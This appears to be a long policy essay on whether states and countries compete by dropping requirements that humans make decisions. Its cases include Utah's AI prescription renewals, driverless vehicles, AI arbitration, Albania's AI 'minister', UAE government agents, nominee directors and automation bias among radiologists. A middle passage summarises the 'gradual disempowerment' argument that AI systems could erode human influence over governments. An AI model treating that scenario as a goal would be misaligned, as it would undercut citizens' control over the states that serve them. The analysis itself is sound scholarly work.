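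Congress might settle part of this. According to Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, a bill introduced by Representative David Schweikert would let AI prescribe under federal law, but only where state law also authorised it, so states could still require a human prescriber.

### States that insist on a clinician

More states have moved in the opposite direction. At least nine now have a law that reserves a health decision for a human in one of two fields:

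- *Refusing insurance cover.* Arizona, California, Maryland, Nebraska, Texas and Washington limit what software may do when an insurer refuses to pay for care.
- *Therapy.* Illinois, Nevada and Rhode Island restrict the use of AI in place of a therapist.

The laws vary in strength. Arizona requires a medical director to review each denial based on medical necessity, while Nebraska only forbids insurers to rely on AI alone. Texas has one of the strictest laws, passed in 2025, which Khan describes as an outright ban on using algorithms to deny benefits. A bill in Illinois would list nursing tasks that AI may not perform, such as assessing patients and deciding when to discharge them. Since January 2026, Oregon has barred any "nonhuman entity" from using a nursing title.

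Texas and Arizona are therefore waiving rules for AI and imposing them at the same time. These policies conflict less than they appear to, because the insurance laws require a human before a company can refuse a patient coverage, whereas Utah's waiver lets software approve prescription renewals. If Doctronic's software decides against a renewal, a doctor takes over. Legislators seem willing to let software grant patients' requests but not refuse them, which is popular with voters. This isn't always safer, since a wrong renewal can hurt a patient as much as a wrong refusal.

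Utah's pilot has not stopped other states from requiring a clinician. The insurance and therapy laws began in 2024 and 2025 and were still spreading in 2026, while the pilot was running and getting national attention.

### Copying without lost business

Utah's agreement covers only Utah residents whose prescriptions go to pharmacists licensed in Utah, so it doesn't help patients in Idaho or draw them away from Idaho's doctors. Yet Idaho was among the states where legislators proposed to license AI. They can't have been trying to win back business lost to Utah's agreement, so this case lacks two steps of regulatory competition, in which business moves to the state with looser rules and other states loosen theirs to win it back.

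Persuasion and lobbying explain the bills better. A company that has permission in one state wants it in the other forty-nine, because it can't serve patients there otherwise. Doctronic's co-chief executive said at the launch that he hoped other states would follow. The Cicero Institute's template makes that easier, because cautious legislatures can copy it even before any state has tried such a law. Good results from Utah might persuade other states too.

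States can still compete for the companies themselves. Doctronic's other co-chief executive, Adam Oskowitz, said the company chose Utah partly because the state had the "most mature" sandbox. The 40 proposals suggest that other firms are drawn to Utah for the same reason. But a firm that tests in Utah doesn't have to leave other states. Doctronic already had doctors in all fifty states and added a service in one of them.

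This would change if other states had to accept prescriptions that Utah's software authorised. The law firm Quarles thinks it is unclear whether a pharmacy in another state could fill one, because most state laws assume a human prescriber. If courts or Congress made these prescriptions valid everywhere, Utah could do for prescribing what South Dakota did for interest rates, and other states' rules would protect very few people.

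### Uber takes its cars to Arizona

Driverless cars have a longer record, and in their case a company did move its cars to another state. On 14 December 2016 Uber started carrying passengers in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without a state testing permit. The permit cost $150 and required companies to report crashes and the times when a human had to take over. Uber argued that it didn't need one, because an employee sat at the wheel and watched the car. A week later California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) revoked the registrations of 16 cars. The next day Uber put them on a truck to Arizona, where Governor Doug Ducey welcomed them and mocked California's bureaucracy.

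Uber had a human at the wheel in both California and Arizona, so it did not leave California to escape a human-decision requirement. It left to avoid needing a permit and having its reports made public. In March 2017 it obtained the permit it had refused and returned to San Francisco, while continuing in Arizona. Its three-month absence did very little harm to California's position. Twenty other companies already held a permit when Uber left, and more than fifty did by mid-2018.

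Arizona later accepted cars with no driver. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, started running some near Phoenix in late 2017. On 1 March 2018, Governor Ducey signed an order confirming that companies could operate such cars if they certified that the cars would obey traffic laws and could stop safely when something failed.

Seventeen days later an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe. The employee at the wheel had been looking at a phone. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software did not recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber had set the Volvo's built-in emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. Some months earlier Uber had cut the staff in each car from two to one. Federal investigators blamed the employee's inattention and Uber's poor safety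 management, and criticised Arizona's lack of oversight.

Ducey suspended Uber's testing, and in May the company closed its Arizona operation and dismissed about 300 people. But Ducey did not suspend other companies or bring back a requirement for a driver. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, and Arizona's legislature wrote the permissive rules into law the following year. Because the state kept its policy after the death showed that Arizonans themselves would be harmed by a mistake, the policy is hard to explain as a small state profiting from harm done elsewhere.

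### California drops the driver and keeps the permit

California had required a trained human in every test car since 2014. In December 2015 the DMV proposed to require a licensed driver even in finished self-driving cars, which Google strongly opposed. A revised draft in autumn 2016 would have let companies run cars with nobody at the wheel. Uber left more than two months later, so its departure didn't start the change, though it may have encouraged officials to finish it. The new rules took effect on 2 April 2018, two weeks after Herzberg's death.

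Michigan is a more likely case of competition. In December 2016, the month Uber left San Francisco, Michigan dropped its 2013 requirement that a human sit in the driver's seat during tests. The state had a lot to lose because of its car industry, and its politicians openly wanted to keep it ahead in the technology. Michigan responded to a threat before it had lost much, as Delaware did when it changed its company law in 2025.

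California no longer requires a human driver, but it has kept a good deal of control over driverless cars. A company needs one DMV permit to test without a driver, another to offer a service, and a third from a different agency to charge for rides. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another car knocked her into the taxi's path. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused it of withholding video of the accident.

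Companies put up with California's stricter rules because a taxi service has to operate where its customers are. Waymo had about 2,500 taxis in November 2025, and more than two-thirds of them were in California, with roughly 1,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area and 700 in Los Angeles. Phoenix, where the rules were lighter and the service had started, had about 500.

Tesla adapted its ride service to the laws of Texas and California. In June 2025 it began offering rides in Austin, Texas, with an employee in the passenger seat and nobody behind the wheel. In the Bay Area, where it had no driverless permit, it used human drivers. The difference in law affected where Tesla tried the technology first, but it didn't stop Tesla from serving customers in California.

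New York still requires a human driver. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing some driverless taxis outside New York City, but she withdrew the plan the next month because it lacked support in the legislature. Waymo wants to serve New York passengers and can't do so from another state, so it can only lobby New York to change its law.

### Driverless trucks in Texas and California

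Truck companies had stronger reasons to choose Texas. A 2017 Texas law let vehicles operate with nobody inside and stopped cities from adding their own rules. California's permits excluded vehicles over 10,000 pounds, so companies couldn't test self-driving heavy trucks on its roads even with a human aboard. Kodiak, based near San Francisco, tested in Texas. TuSimple, based in San Diego, sent a truck with nobody in it about 80 miles through Arizona in December 2021. California kept the head offices and many of the engineers but lost the road testing, along with the drivers and depots it requires.

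In May 2025 Aurora, another self-driving truck company, began regular deliveries between Dallas and Houston with nobody at the wheel. Within weeks it put an employee back in the driver's seat to observe, because Paccar, the truck's manufacturer, asked it to. Texas law didn't require an observer. Similarly, insurers demanded more of shipowners than a lenient flag state did.

Truck drivers' unions wanted the law to require a trained human in every heavy self-driving vehicle. California's legislature passed a bill to do this in 2023, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He vetoed another version in 2024. Newsom argued that the DMV already had the power to regulate these trucks, and the state's economic development office had warned that the 2023 bill would stifle innovation. Kentucky passed a law in 2024 that legalised self-driving vehicles but required a human in the heaviest trucks. That requirement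 was due to lapse at the end of July 2026.

In April 2025 California's DMV proposed to allow self-driving heavy trucks on its roads in stages. A company would have to test for 500,000 miles with a human driver before it could apply to test without one. Of all the cases here, this looks most like a state loosening its rules in response to competition from another, because California had watched testing go to Texas for years before it acted. But the DMV had other reasons too, including the record driverless cars had built up in the meantime, and it did not propose to match Texas's rules.

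Texas, meanwhile, became stricter. A law it passed in 2025 requires companies to have state authorisation to run driverless vehicles commercially, and lets officials withdraw that authorisation if a vehicle proves dangerous. The requirement took effect in 2026. Two large states that began with very different rules have thus moved towards a similar arrangement, in which companies can operate without a human driver if they have a permit. That is closer to Magnuson's race to the middle than to a race to the bottom.

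Freight gives California some leverage it never had over testing. A truck from Los Angeles to Phoenix covers about 370 miles, about 225 of them in California. As long as California bars driverless trucks, a carrier on that route has to pay a driver for most of the journey, however relaxed Arizona's rules are. It could run the last 150 miles without one, but would then need a depot near the border to drop the driver off. Some importers might send their goods through Houston instead of Californian ports, but anything bound for a shop in Los Angeles still has to travel on Californian roads.

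## Could competition reach judges, ministers and other public offices?

A truck company can choose which state to test in, but a taxpayer can't choose a different tax office and a defendant can't choose a different criminal court. If Portugal let software decide tax appeals and Spain did not, a Spaniard who preferred the software would have to move to Portugal. Some rich people emigrate for lower tax rates, but hardly anyone would move because of who decides tax appeals. A government would therefore attract little business from abroad by replacing most of its officials with software.

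### Public services sold to outsiders

Governments sell a few official functions to people who live elsewhere, and company registries are the largest example. Several countries also run commercial courts that foreign firms can name in their contracts, even if the dispute has no other link to the country. Singapore opened one in 2015, after changing its constitution so that foreign judges could sit on it. Like Norway with its second ship register, Singapore relaxed its rules for international business and kept them for everyone else. But it brought in foreign judges for their reputation, whereas a software judge would have to attract firms by being cheap and fast.

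Arbitration is a better test. The parties to a contract agree that a private person, the *arbitrator*, will settle their disputes, and courts enforce the arbitrator's decision, called an *award*. Arbitrators are not public officials, but they do a judge's work. The parties also choose a *seat*, the place whose law governs the arbitration and whose courts can cancel the award. They can hold the hearing elsewhere or online. Changing the seat takes one line in a contract, so if countries competed by dropping the requirement for a human judge, they would probably start with arbitration.

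### Who may be an arbitrator?

Article 1450 of France's code of civil procedure allows only a natural person to act as an arbitrator. A company named in a contract may organise the arbitration but not decide it. Dutch and Scottish law also restrict the role to individuals. England's Arbitration Act 1996 and the US Federal Arbitration Act contain no such rule, although their drafters plainly had humans in mind. The English act, for example, ends an arbitrator's authority when the arbitrator dies.

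The French rule, Article 1450, applies only to domestic arbitration. The code lists the domestic provisions that also apply to international arbitration, and Article 1450 is not among them. The rule therefore covers disputes inside France, where the parties have little reason to look abroad, and leaves out the international cases for which Paris competes with London and Singapore. This limit was not a response to AI, since the rule is decades old and was meant to stop companies from acting as arbitrators.

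Countries compete to be the seat of arbitrations. Britain reformed its arbitration law in 2025, and the government promoted the reform as a way to keep London attractive. It valued arbitration at £2.5 billion or more a year to the economy. The reform did not address who may be an arbitrator. No country appears to have changed its law to attract arbitrations decided by software.

One reason may be that firms can already use software to settle disputes without a change in the law. Two companies can agree in their contract to accept a program's answer on, say, how much one owes the other for a late delivery. A court can enforce that agreement like any other contract term. But the companies give up the main advantage of an arbitration award, which is that courts in most of the world will enforce it.

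### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a private non-profit organisation, launched what it calls an AI arbitrator on 3 November 2025. According to the AAA's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the system handles two-party construction disputes that need no hearing. Both parties must opt in. Dominic Sinnott, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, describes this as the first time a major arbitration body has let parties choose an AI arbitrator.

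Travers Smith's *AI arbitrators* reports that developers trained the American Arbitration Association (AAA)'s AI arbitrator on more than 1,500 earlier construction awards. The system analyses the parties' documents and drafts an award with reasons. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, revises it if necessary and issues the final award. Only a human can issue the final award, according to the AAA's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*. Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, described the same division of work in May 2026, so the AAA had not reduced the human's formal role in the system's first six months.

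The system seems to have had little use so far. Trend Hunter's *American Arbitration Association AI Arbitrator Is Now Available* (2026), a short item on a website about new products, reported in March that the system was processing its first official case. The law firm Akin's *International Arbitration* (2026) advised companies with international disputes to manage the risks of such tools.

The AAA kept a human arbitrator even though the Federal Arbitration Act does not expressly require one. It presumably thought that customers would not trust an award made without a human, or that courts might not enforce such an award. If so, repealing a human-decision requirement would do little to change what arbitration bodies offer.

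### What foreign courts can refuse

An arbitration award is valuable because of the New York Convention of 1958, a treaty under which courts in more than 170 countries enforce awards made in other countries. If a builder wins $2 million in an arbitration seated in Singapore and the losing firm's money is in the Netherlands, the builder can ask a Dutch court to collect it.

The Dutch court may refuse to enforce the award on a short list of grounds. One is that the parties did not appoint the arbitrators as they had agreed or, if they had no agreement, as the law of the seat requires. If the parties chose software and the seat allowed it, this objection would fail. The court may also refuse if enforcement would violate Dutch public policy. The losing firm could argue that enforcing a decision made without a human judge would do so, but courts usually interpret public policy narrowly, so this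 argument might well fail. The firm could also argue that the decision isn't an arbitration award at all, since the convention does not define an arbitrator.

Even a small risk of refusal could cancel out the savings. Suppose the software would save the builder $50,000 in fees. If it raised the chance that the Dutch court refuses the $2 million award by more than 2.5 percentage points, the builder would do better to pay for a human arbitrator. This calculation slightly overstates the loss, because the builder might be able to start again with one, but that would also take time and money.

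A permissive seat of arbitration can therefore offer only what foreign courts will accept, just as a lenient flag is of little use to a ship that ports turn away. This protection would weaken if many countries allowed software arbitrators at home, because their courts would then find it hard to rule that the same practice abroad violates public policy.

The convention matters less when both sides and their money are in one country, and AI arbitration could do the most harm in these cases. American companies often put arbitration clauses in the standard terms that customers and employees have to accept. A phone company could name a software arbitrator in those terms, and few customers would notice. A state might try to prevent this by requiring human arbitrators, but the Federal Arbitration Act overrides many state laws that place special restrictions on arbitration. If courts applied it here,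 states would lose this protection without repealing it, as happened with their limits on interest rates. The AAA's system covers only construction disputes in which both sides have opted in, so it excludes these consumer and employment cases.

### Voters who compare governments

Governments can also put pressure on one another when nobody moves between their jurisdictions, because voters compare them. Besley and Case tested this idea, called "yardstick competition", on taxes in American states between 1960 and 1988. Governors who could run for re-election tended to raise taxes when neighbouring states did, while governors who could not run again showed no visible response to their neighbours. One would expect this pattern if governors feared that voters would compare them.

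The same could happen with waiting times. Suppose human officials in one town take 30 days to decide on a building permit, while software in a neighboring town takes one day. The software wrongly refuses 3% of applicants, and the officials wrongly refuse 2%. Out of 10,000 applicants, all would notice the 29 days saved, but only 100 more would be wrongly refused, and many of them would never learn that the refusal was wrong. Voters who compare the towns would probably want the software, whether or not the time saved justifies the extra mistakes.

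Comparisons between countries can also discourage automation once software's mistakes become public. From 2016 Australia's government used an unlawful automated calculation, known as Robodebt, to claim money back from people who had received welfare payments. It wrongly demanded at least A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people, and in 2023 a royal commission condemned the scheme. A minister elsewhere who wants to automate a benefits office now has to explain why the result would be different.

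Besley and Case's evidence concerns tax rates, which are easy to compare. Nobody has shown that voters compare governments by how much decision-making each one leaves to software.

### Would a state that keeps its human officials fall behind?

A more worrying possibility is that states that keep humans in office become poorer and weaker than states that do not. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments have served their citizens partly because they depended on them. Citizens pay taxes and serve as officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and often listen to them less. If AI systems did most of the work and produced most of the tax revenue, the same might happen in every state.

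Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons why governments would let this happen:

- States that rely on humans for defence, regulation or economic development may lose ground to rivals that give more power to AI.
- Software can run an administration faster and, in the long term, more cheaply.
- Software officials, if the government can control them, do not take bribes, build their own power bases or refuse orders on principle.

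Only rivalry between states counts as competition here. A government with no rivals might still replace its officials to save money or tighten its control. If many governments did so for those reasons, they would be making the same change independently, without competing.

The argument from rivalry is strongest for defence, where a state that waits for a human decision might lose a battle, and much weaker for judges. European countries spend on average about 0.3% of their national income on courts, prosecutors and legal aid. Even if software could do all of that work for free, a country that kept its human judges five years longer than its rivals would spend only about an extra 1.5% of one year's national income. Slow courts also hold up business, which would add to the cost, but a country can use AI to prepare cases faster while a human still gives the judgment. Anyone claiming that human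 judges are a serious handicap would have to show that this last step is what slows the country down.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards catastrophe, with each change strengthening the next and no meaningful opposition. Jedlička draws on the historian Alex Roland, who compared a new technology to an open door, which people can still decide not to walk through. The American laws that reserve health decisions for clinicians are an example of people making that choice.

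Kulveit and colleagues considered opposition but expect it to weaken. Companies that profit from replacing humans would spend some of the money on influencing laws and public opinion, which would help them replace more. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether people would organise while they still have enough influence to win. Jedlička does not show that they would. Jedlička's more modest claim, that some countries may resist or reverse the change while others go ahead, is easier to accept. But it doesn't fully answer the argument from rivalry, because a country that resists could still lose power to one that does not.

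### Is the fear of losing justified?

Politicians often oppose rules on AI because they fear that a rival will get ahead. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, examines this argument as it applies to safety rules for AI developers, mainly in the United States and China. The argument makes sense only if going faster produces a lasting lead, the rules slow a country down enough to matter, and getting ahead brings more security than the rules would have provided. Abiri thinks all three conditions are doubtful.

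The best evidence suggests that a country's lead in AI would not last. On one public ranking, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI. Likewise, if one country developed software that decided tax appeals well, others could soon buy or build something similar, so they would lose little by waiting to see how it worked.

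Abiri's argument that rules don't slow a country down is less convincing here. It relies partly on research about environmental rules, which sometimes push firms to find cheaper methods. Requiring a human to decide each case takes time.

Abiri shows why a country need not hurry to be the first to adopt a technology, while Kulveit and colleagues are more concerned with a country that never adopts it. The rapid spread of a technology does not help a country whose own law forbids its use. Together, the arguments support waiting for evidence more than they support keeping a rule permanently.

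An unjustified fear can still change the law. Abiri notes that in May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters warned of losing to China, but the ban did not become law. In 2023 China dropped a plan to require a licence for every generative AI service, and scholars suggest that competition was one reason. In both cases, lawmakers considered freeing companies that make or sell AI from regulation, but neither proposal would have put software in a public office.

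### What Albania's AI minister may decide

Albania went further, at least in name, when Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI system with a human-looking avatar, as a minister in September 2025. bne IntelliNews' *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet* reports that he planned to transfer decisions on public contracts to Diella gradually, to prevent bribery.

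Despite the announcement, the presidential decree of 12 September did not list Diella among the ministers. It gave Rama responsibility for "the establishment and functioning" of the virtual minister, as quoted by AI World. DW reports that Article 100 of Albania's constitution requires every member of the cabinet to be a natural person. According to Newsday (2025), President Bajram Begaj avoided calling the role a ministerial post when asked whether the appointment broke the constitution.

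The government answered its critics in a speech to parliament delivered by the avatar, Diella. The speech argued that the constitution did not mention flesh or blood, and that Diella was there to help people, not replace them (Semini, 2025, *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament*). The reply is clever, but it doesn't give Diella any legal power. As the decree stands, Diella can't lawfully decide anything as a minister, and Rama is responsible for whatever it does. Diella would have a great deal of influence if officials followed its advice on every contract, but it is hard to tell whether they do. DW found that the government had given no details of how humans supervise it.

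Rama's motives were mainly domestic. The European Union, which Albania wants to join, has repeatedly criticised corruption in Albania's public contracts. Diella has not solved that problem, because the people who build and run the software can still take bribes. A year after the appointment, ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported that the agency that developed Diella was under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig tenders.

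### What the Emirates have delegated

The United Arab Emirates announced a much larger programme in April 2026, when its government promised to move half of its sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* describes the aim as "autonomous execution and decision-making", and adds that the government will judge ministers partly by how quickly they adopt the technology. This makes the country's ministries compete with each other, which may do more to remove humans from decisions than anything a foreign government does.

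Middle East AI News reports that the UAE government presented its first four agents in May, and that the first projects were in routine work such as tax audits and buying supplies. By November the government had launched FedAI, a shared platform for government AI (The National, *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'*, 2026), and two days after the launch it announced 17 outside partners (Gokulan, *UAE's next AI leap*, 2026).

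At the top of the UAE government, AI has an advisory role. The Dubai Media Office announced that an AI system would become an advisory member of the cabinet and of the boards of federal bodies in January 2026. The cabinet later approved 32 specialised AI advisors, which assess proposals and make recommendations to ministers. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government* also mentions a system to issue cabinet decisions with the help of AI, "within a governed framework", but does not explain who makes the decisions.

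Officials describe their approach as "Human leads, AI enables" (*UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (ANI, 2026)), which is hard to reconcile with April's promise of autonomous decisions. The announcements do not name any office that a human has given up or any law that the government repealed to accommodate software. An agent that picks which companies to audit may affect those companies more than a non-voting advisor affects the cabinet, so the tax office is probably the first place to look for delegated power.

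The Emirates have a competitive motive. Close to nine in ten residents are foreigners, many of whom could work elsewhere, and the country wants international companies to set up there. Industry experts told Ibrahim (2026) that faster and more predictable government could give it an economic advantage. Someone choosing between Dubai and Singapore might well care how long a visa or business licence takes, but they would not care whether a human had signed it, so Singapore could respond by hiring more staff or improving its forms.

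### Has anyone followed?

No government appears to have cited Albania or the Emirates as a reason to let software hold an office, though both countries have advertised what they did. Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports that Rama told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that Albania had been first, and the Emirates' announcements also claim a world first. Being first brings publicity that a second country would not get, so governments that want it have a reason to try something new, but not to copy Diella.

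Kazakhstan has come closest to following Albania's example. In October 2025, a month after Diella's appointment, Kazakhstan's state investment fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced that an AI system had joined its board with a vote. The vote gives the system more formal power than Diella or the Emirates' cabinet advisor has. But Kazakhstan had lost no business to Albania, and the board's human directors can outvote the system.

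## Can a jurisdiction keep the human on paper and compete anyway?

A government that wants to attract business can keep a human-decision requirement but stop checking whether the human really decides. A firm can then practice *nominal compliance*, satisfying the law with someone who signs whatever the owner or the software has already decided.

A state that requires human review but accepts cursory reviews can save a firm almost as much as repeal would. In the example of East and West, a human review cost $40. If that pays for ten minutes of a reviewer's time, a reviewer who approves each file in ten seconds costs about 67 cents. A firm would save more than $39 per decision by moving to a state that accepted such reviews, well above the $25 it cost to move. The two states' laws would look the same on this point, because both would still require a human.

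### The directors of Sark

The best-documented case concerns company directors. In the 1990s, Sark, a small island in the English Channel, had no income or company tax, no company law and no regulation of directors. Edwards (1998), in *Review of Financial Regulation in the Crown Dependencies*, a report for the British government, estimated that Sark's 575 residents held 15,000 or more directorships. Three residents appeared to hold between 1,600 and 3,000 each. The figures are rough because some of the companies may already have closed.

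Most of the companies were registered in the Isle of Man, which required every company to have at least two individuals as directors. Thousands of companies met this requirement for human decision-makers by hiring *nominee directors*, who lent their names and left the decisions to the owner. Some also gave the owner an undated letter of resignation and a power of attorney covering all their powers. A company with directors on Sark could claim to be resident there for tax, and neither island required it to disclose its owner. The Isle of Man charged £750 a year in fees, and a pair of directors cost about £100.

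*Stamping out the Sark Lark* (Piggott, 1999) reports that by January 1999 one Sark resident, Philip Croshaw, had lent his name as a director to 3,378 companies, for £50 to £400 each. In a 2,000-hour working year, he could have given each company about 35 minutes. After one of them, a car hire firm, collapsed with debts of £570,000, a judge in Manchester banned him from being a director of any British company. A court in Guernsey, the larger island whose financial regulator was trying to stop the practice, followed in June. Accepting so many posts was legal, but the courts objected that he did nothing in them.

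A court also convicted Croshaw of offences connected with another company, although he knew nothing about what it had done. A nominee can therefore serve one purpose of a human-decision requirement, by giving the authorities somebody to punish. But Croshaw had no influence over the decision, and the people who made it stayed hidden.

The British government said that the Manchester ruling had struck a "fatal blow" against nominee directors. The Irish Times' *Lark in the Sark targeted* reported that Ireland, another popular place to register such companies, was preparing legislation. In 1999, Ireland limited most people to 25 directorships. Guernsey passed a law to license people who act as directors for a living. One Sark director told Piggott that the number of islanders in the business had fallen below 100.

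Several of the busiest nominee directors left Sark. *'Fatal Blow' Against Sham Corporate Directors Not So Fatal After All*, from the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, traced former residents to Cyprus, Dubai, Mauritius and Nevis, where they carried on. Eight people linked to one of these nominee businesses had between them been directors of 3,613 British companies and 1,830 in the British Virgin Islands. The South China Morning Post reported that the same investigation connected 28 nominees to more than 21,500 companies, an average of about 770 each. Jesse Hester, one of the nominees, insisted through a lawyer that he was a genuine director who could refuse to sign documents.

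Britain still required its companies to have directors, but those directors could live anywhere, so Guernsey's crackdown only moved the nominees elsewhere. Edwards had expected other financial centres to take the business. This was competition over enforcement, but it did not become a race to the bottom because Guernsey responded by becoming stricter. Sark was damaging the reputation of Guernsey's finance industry, which was worth more than £100 billion, while directorships brought in perhaps 10% to 15% of Sark's income.

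### What outsiders made the havens add

A rule that applied to many tax havens at once would leave nominees with fewer places to go. The European Union could demand one because it was drawing up a blacklist of uncooperative tax jurisdictions. One of its complaints was that companies reported large profits in places where they did almost nothing. Guernsey, the Isle of Man and Jersey (2018) describe this process in joint guidance on the laws they passed in response. The Cayman Islands, the British Virgin Islands and others passed similar *economic-substance laws*, which took effect around 2019.

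The threat worked quickly. In March 2019 the EU left Guernsey off the blacklist after confirming that the island had kept its promise, according to the law firm Carey Olsen. The OECD also began reviewing the rules in 12 jurisdictions with little or no company tax, the Tax Foundation reports. The OECD still checks them every year and finished its fifth round in November 2025, according to its *BEPS Action 5 jurisdictions make further progress in addressing harmful tax practices* (2026).

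The laws cover mobile businesses such as banking, insurance, shipping and fund management. A company in one of these must generally have adequate staff, spending and premises in the haven, and must be "directed and managed" there. Mondaq's *Let's talk about Jersey economic substance holding company business* lists what this means under Jersey's law:

- The board meets in Jersey as often as its decisions require.
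- At each meeting, enough directors to form a quorum are physically present.
- The directors have the knowledge and expertise to do the board's work.
- The minutes record the strategic decisions made at the meeting.
- The company keeps its minutes and other records in Jersey.

These conditions would have put Croshaw out of business. If each of his 3,378 companies had held two one-hour meetings a year, attending them all would have taken him 6,756 hours, more than three years of full-time work. Havens rarely have to add human decision-makers, and they did so in this case because larger economies could punish them if they refused.

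However, the conditions do not settle who makes the decisions. The list does not require directors to live in Jersey, so they can fly in for the day. An owner in London can send the board a finished plan, and the directors can discuss it for an hour, approve it and record the decision as their own. They could do the same with a plan written by software. Competent people would at least have had a chance to refuse the plan, which was not the case with Sark's nominees.

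A company can also avoid the test by being resident for tax in another country, although ACC Docket's *Regulators Go One Step Further with New Economic Substance Laws* notes that it must supply evidence, such as a foreign tax certificate. Air Corporate, a company that sells offshore services, reports that the United Arab Emirates withdrew its separate substance rules for financial years starting from 2023. The country introduced a general tax on company profits the same year. The EU and the OECD wanted to protect tax revenue, and human directors were useful evidence that a company was really there. Their pressure would not necessarily protect a human-decision requirement unrelated to tax.

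### Did the laws change who decides?

Only five of the twelve havens that passed such laws in 2019 publish employment figures for the industries covered. Cabral, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Treasure Islands, Real Jobs?*, found little overall change in those figures by 2022. This evidence is weak because totals can hide changes in who does the work and because the pandemic affected employment in the same years.

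Cabral and colleagues had much better data on Madeira, a Portuguese island that had let many international firms pay no company tax. In 2011 more than 400 of these firms shared a 100-square-metre room. From 2012 firms had to employ a minimum number of people to qualify for a low tax rate of 4% to 5%. A firm with taxable income of up to €2 million needed one worker, and one with €26 million to €40 million needed 51.

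Total employment in the scheme hardly changed, but the share of workers employed by several firms at once and the share on part-time contracts both more than tripled. Many of the firms had the same owners, so they could easily put one person on several payrolls. People who joined after the reform earned about 30% less than similar workers already in the scheme, and many went to firms that had previously employed nobody. Before the reform, labour had cost firms only about 5% of what they saved in tax, so many could presumably have afforded more full-time staff, but the rule let them share workers instead.

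*Do Substance Rules Have Substance?* (Gschossmann and Pfrang, 2026) found a similar response to EU tax rules. These rules impose extra tax on a multinational's income in a low-tax country, but exempt subsidiaries that do real business there. When more EU countries had to adopt such rules after 2016, subsidiaries in low-tax countries spent more on staff but did not increase their investment, while related companies in high-tax countries cut staff. The multinationals had apparently moved people, or at least their payroll entries, from one subsidiary to another.

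Both studies show that firms respond to substance rules by changing where and how they employ people, often in the cheapest way available. Neither study examined how boards reached their decisions, and there is no good evidence yet that such rules have changed where the real decisions are made.

### An exemption for a human in the loop

American technology companies have asked for a rule that would reward them for having a token human. Miller (2025), in *US states debate 'human in the loop' exemption in proposed AI legislation*, reported that lobbyists wanted state legislators to exempt AI systems with a "human in the loop" from new laws. The lobbyists argued that this would encourage compliance and innovation. Consumer advocates warned that it could help companies escape regulation.

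The lobbyists' argument is reasonable where a loan officer really makes each decision and uses software only for advice, since applicants may not need all the protections they would need against a machine. An exemption could also encourage firms to keep such officers, but it rewards firms for using the cheapest human who qualifies. Suppose a law's notices, assessments and appeals cost a firm $2 per decision. A ten-second human review costs 67 cents, so adding one saves the firm $1.33 even if the reviewer never changes anything. A proper review costs $40, and no firm would pay that to avoid a $2 cost.

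The wording of the law also matters. Miller described exemptions for systems that involve humans in their "training, evaluation and operation". If involvement in any one of these were enough, almost every system would qualify, because people help to train and test nearly all of them. Article 22 of the GDPR leaves a similar but narrower gap, because it covers only decisions based *solely* on automated processing.

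Tax law shows how firms can respond to exemptions. In 2006 the EU's top court required eleven countries to exempt subsidiaries with real activity from their anti-avoidance taxes. Gschossmann and Pfrang found that the multinationals affected then increased the share of new subsidiaries they set up in low-tax countries by 28%. The new subsidiaries seem to have had some real staff and investment, but the exemption still brought back much of the business the tax was meant to discourage.

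A state could use a broad exemption to compete while still claiming to regulate AI. Crootof and colleagues list regulatory arbitrage as one of the ways the law already encourages firms to add a human. They want lawmakers to decide what the human is for and then regulate the person and the software as one system.

### How often do reviewers correct the software?

Even a conscientious expert may follow software too readily. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast scans on a standard scale for signs of cancer. With each scan, they showed a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten of these ratings were correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

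| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least experienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In the last column, a radiologist could be correct only by rejecting the software's suggestion. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating in between two and three of these 12 cases, and the most experienced in between five and six. Some may also have replaced a wrong suggestion with another wrong rating, so the radiologists probably disagreed with the software somewhat more often than these figures show.

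The experiment was small, with five radiologists in the most experienced group, and no patient's health depended on the answers. The software was also wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. Reviewers of better software would see fewer mistakes, but might also become less alert to them. Even so, the experiment showed that reviewers who are qualified, can see the scans and are free to disagree can still miss most of the software's errors.

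### Telling a real reviewer from a nominal one

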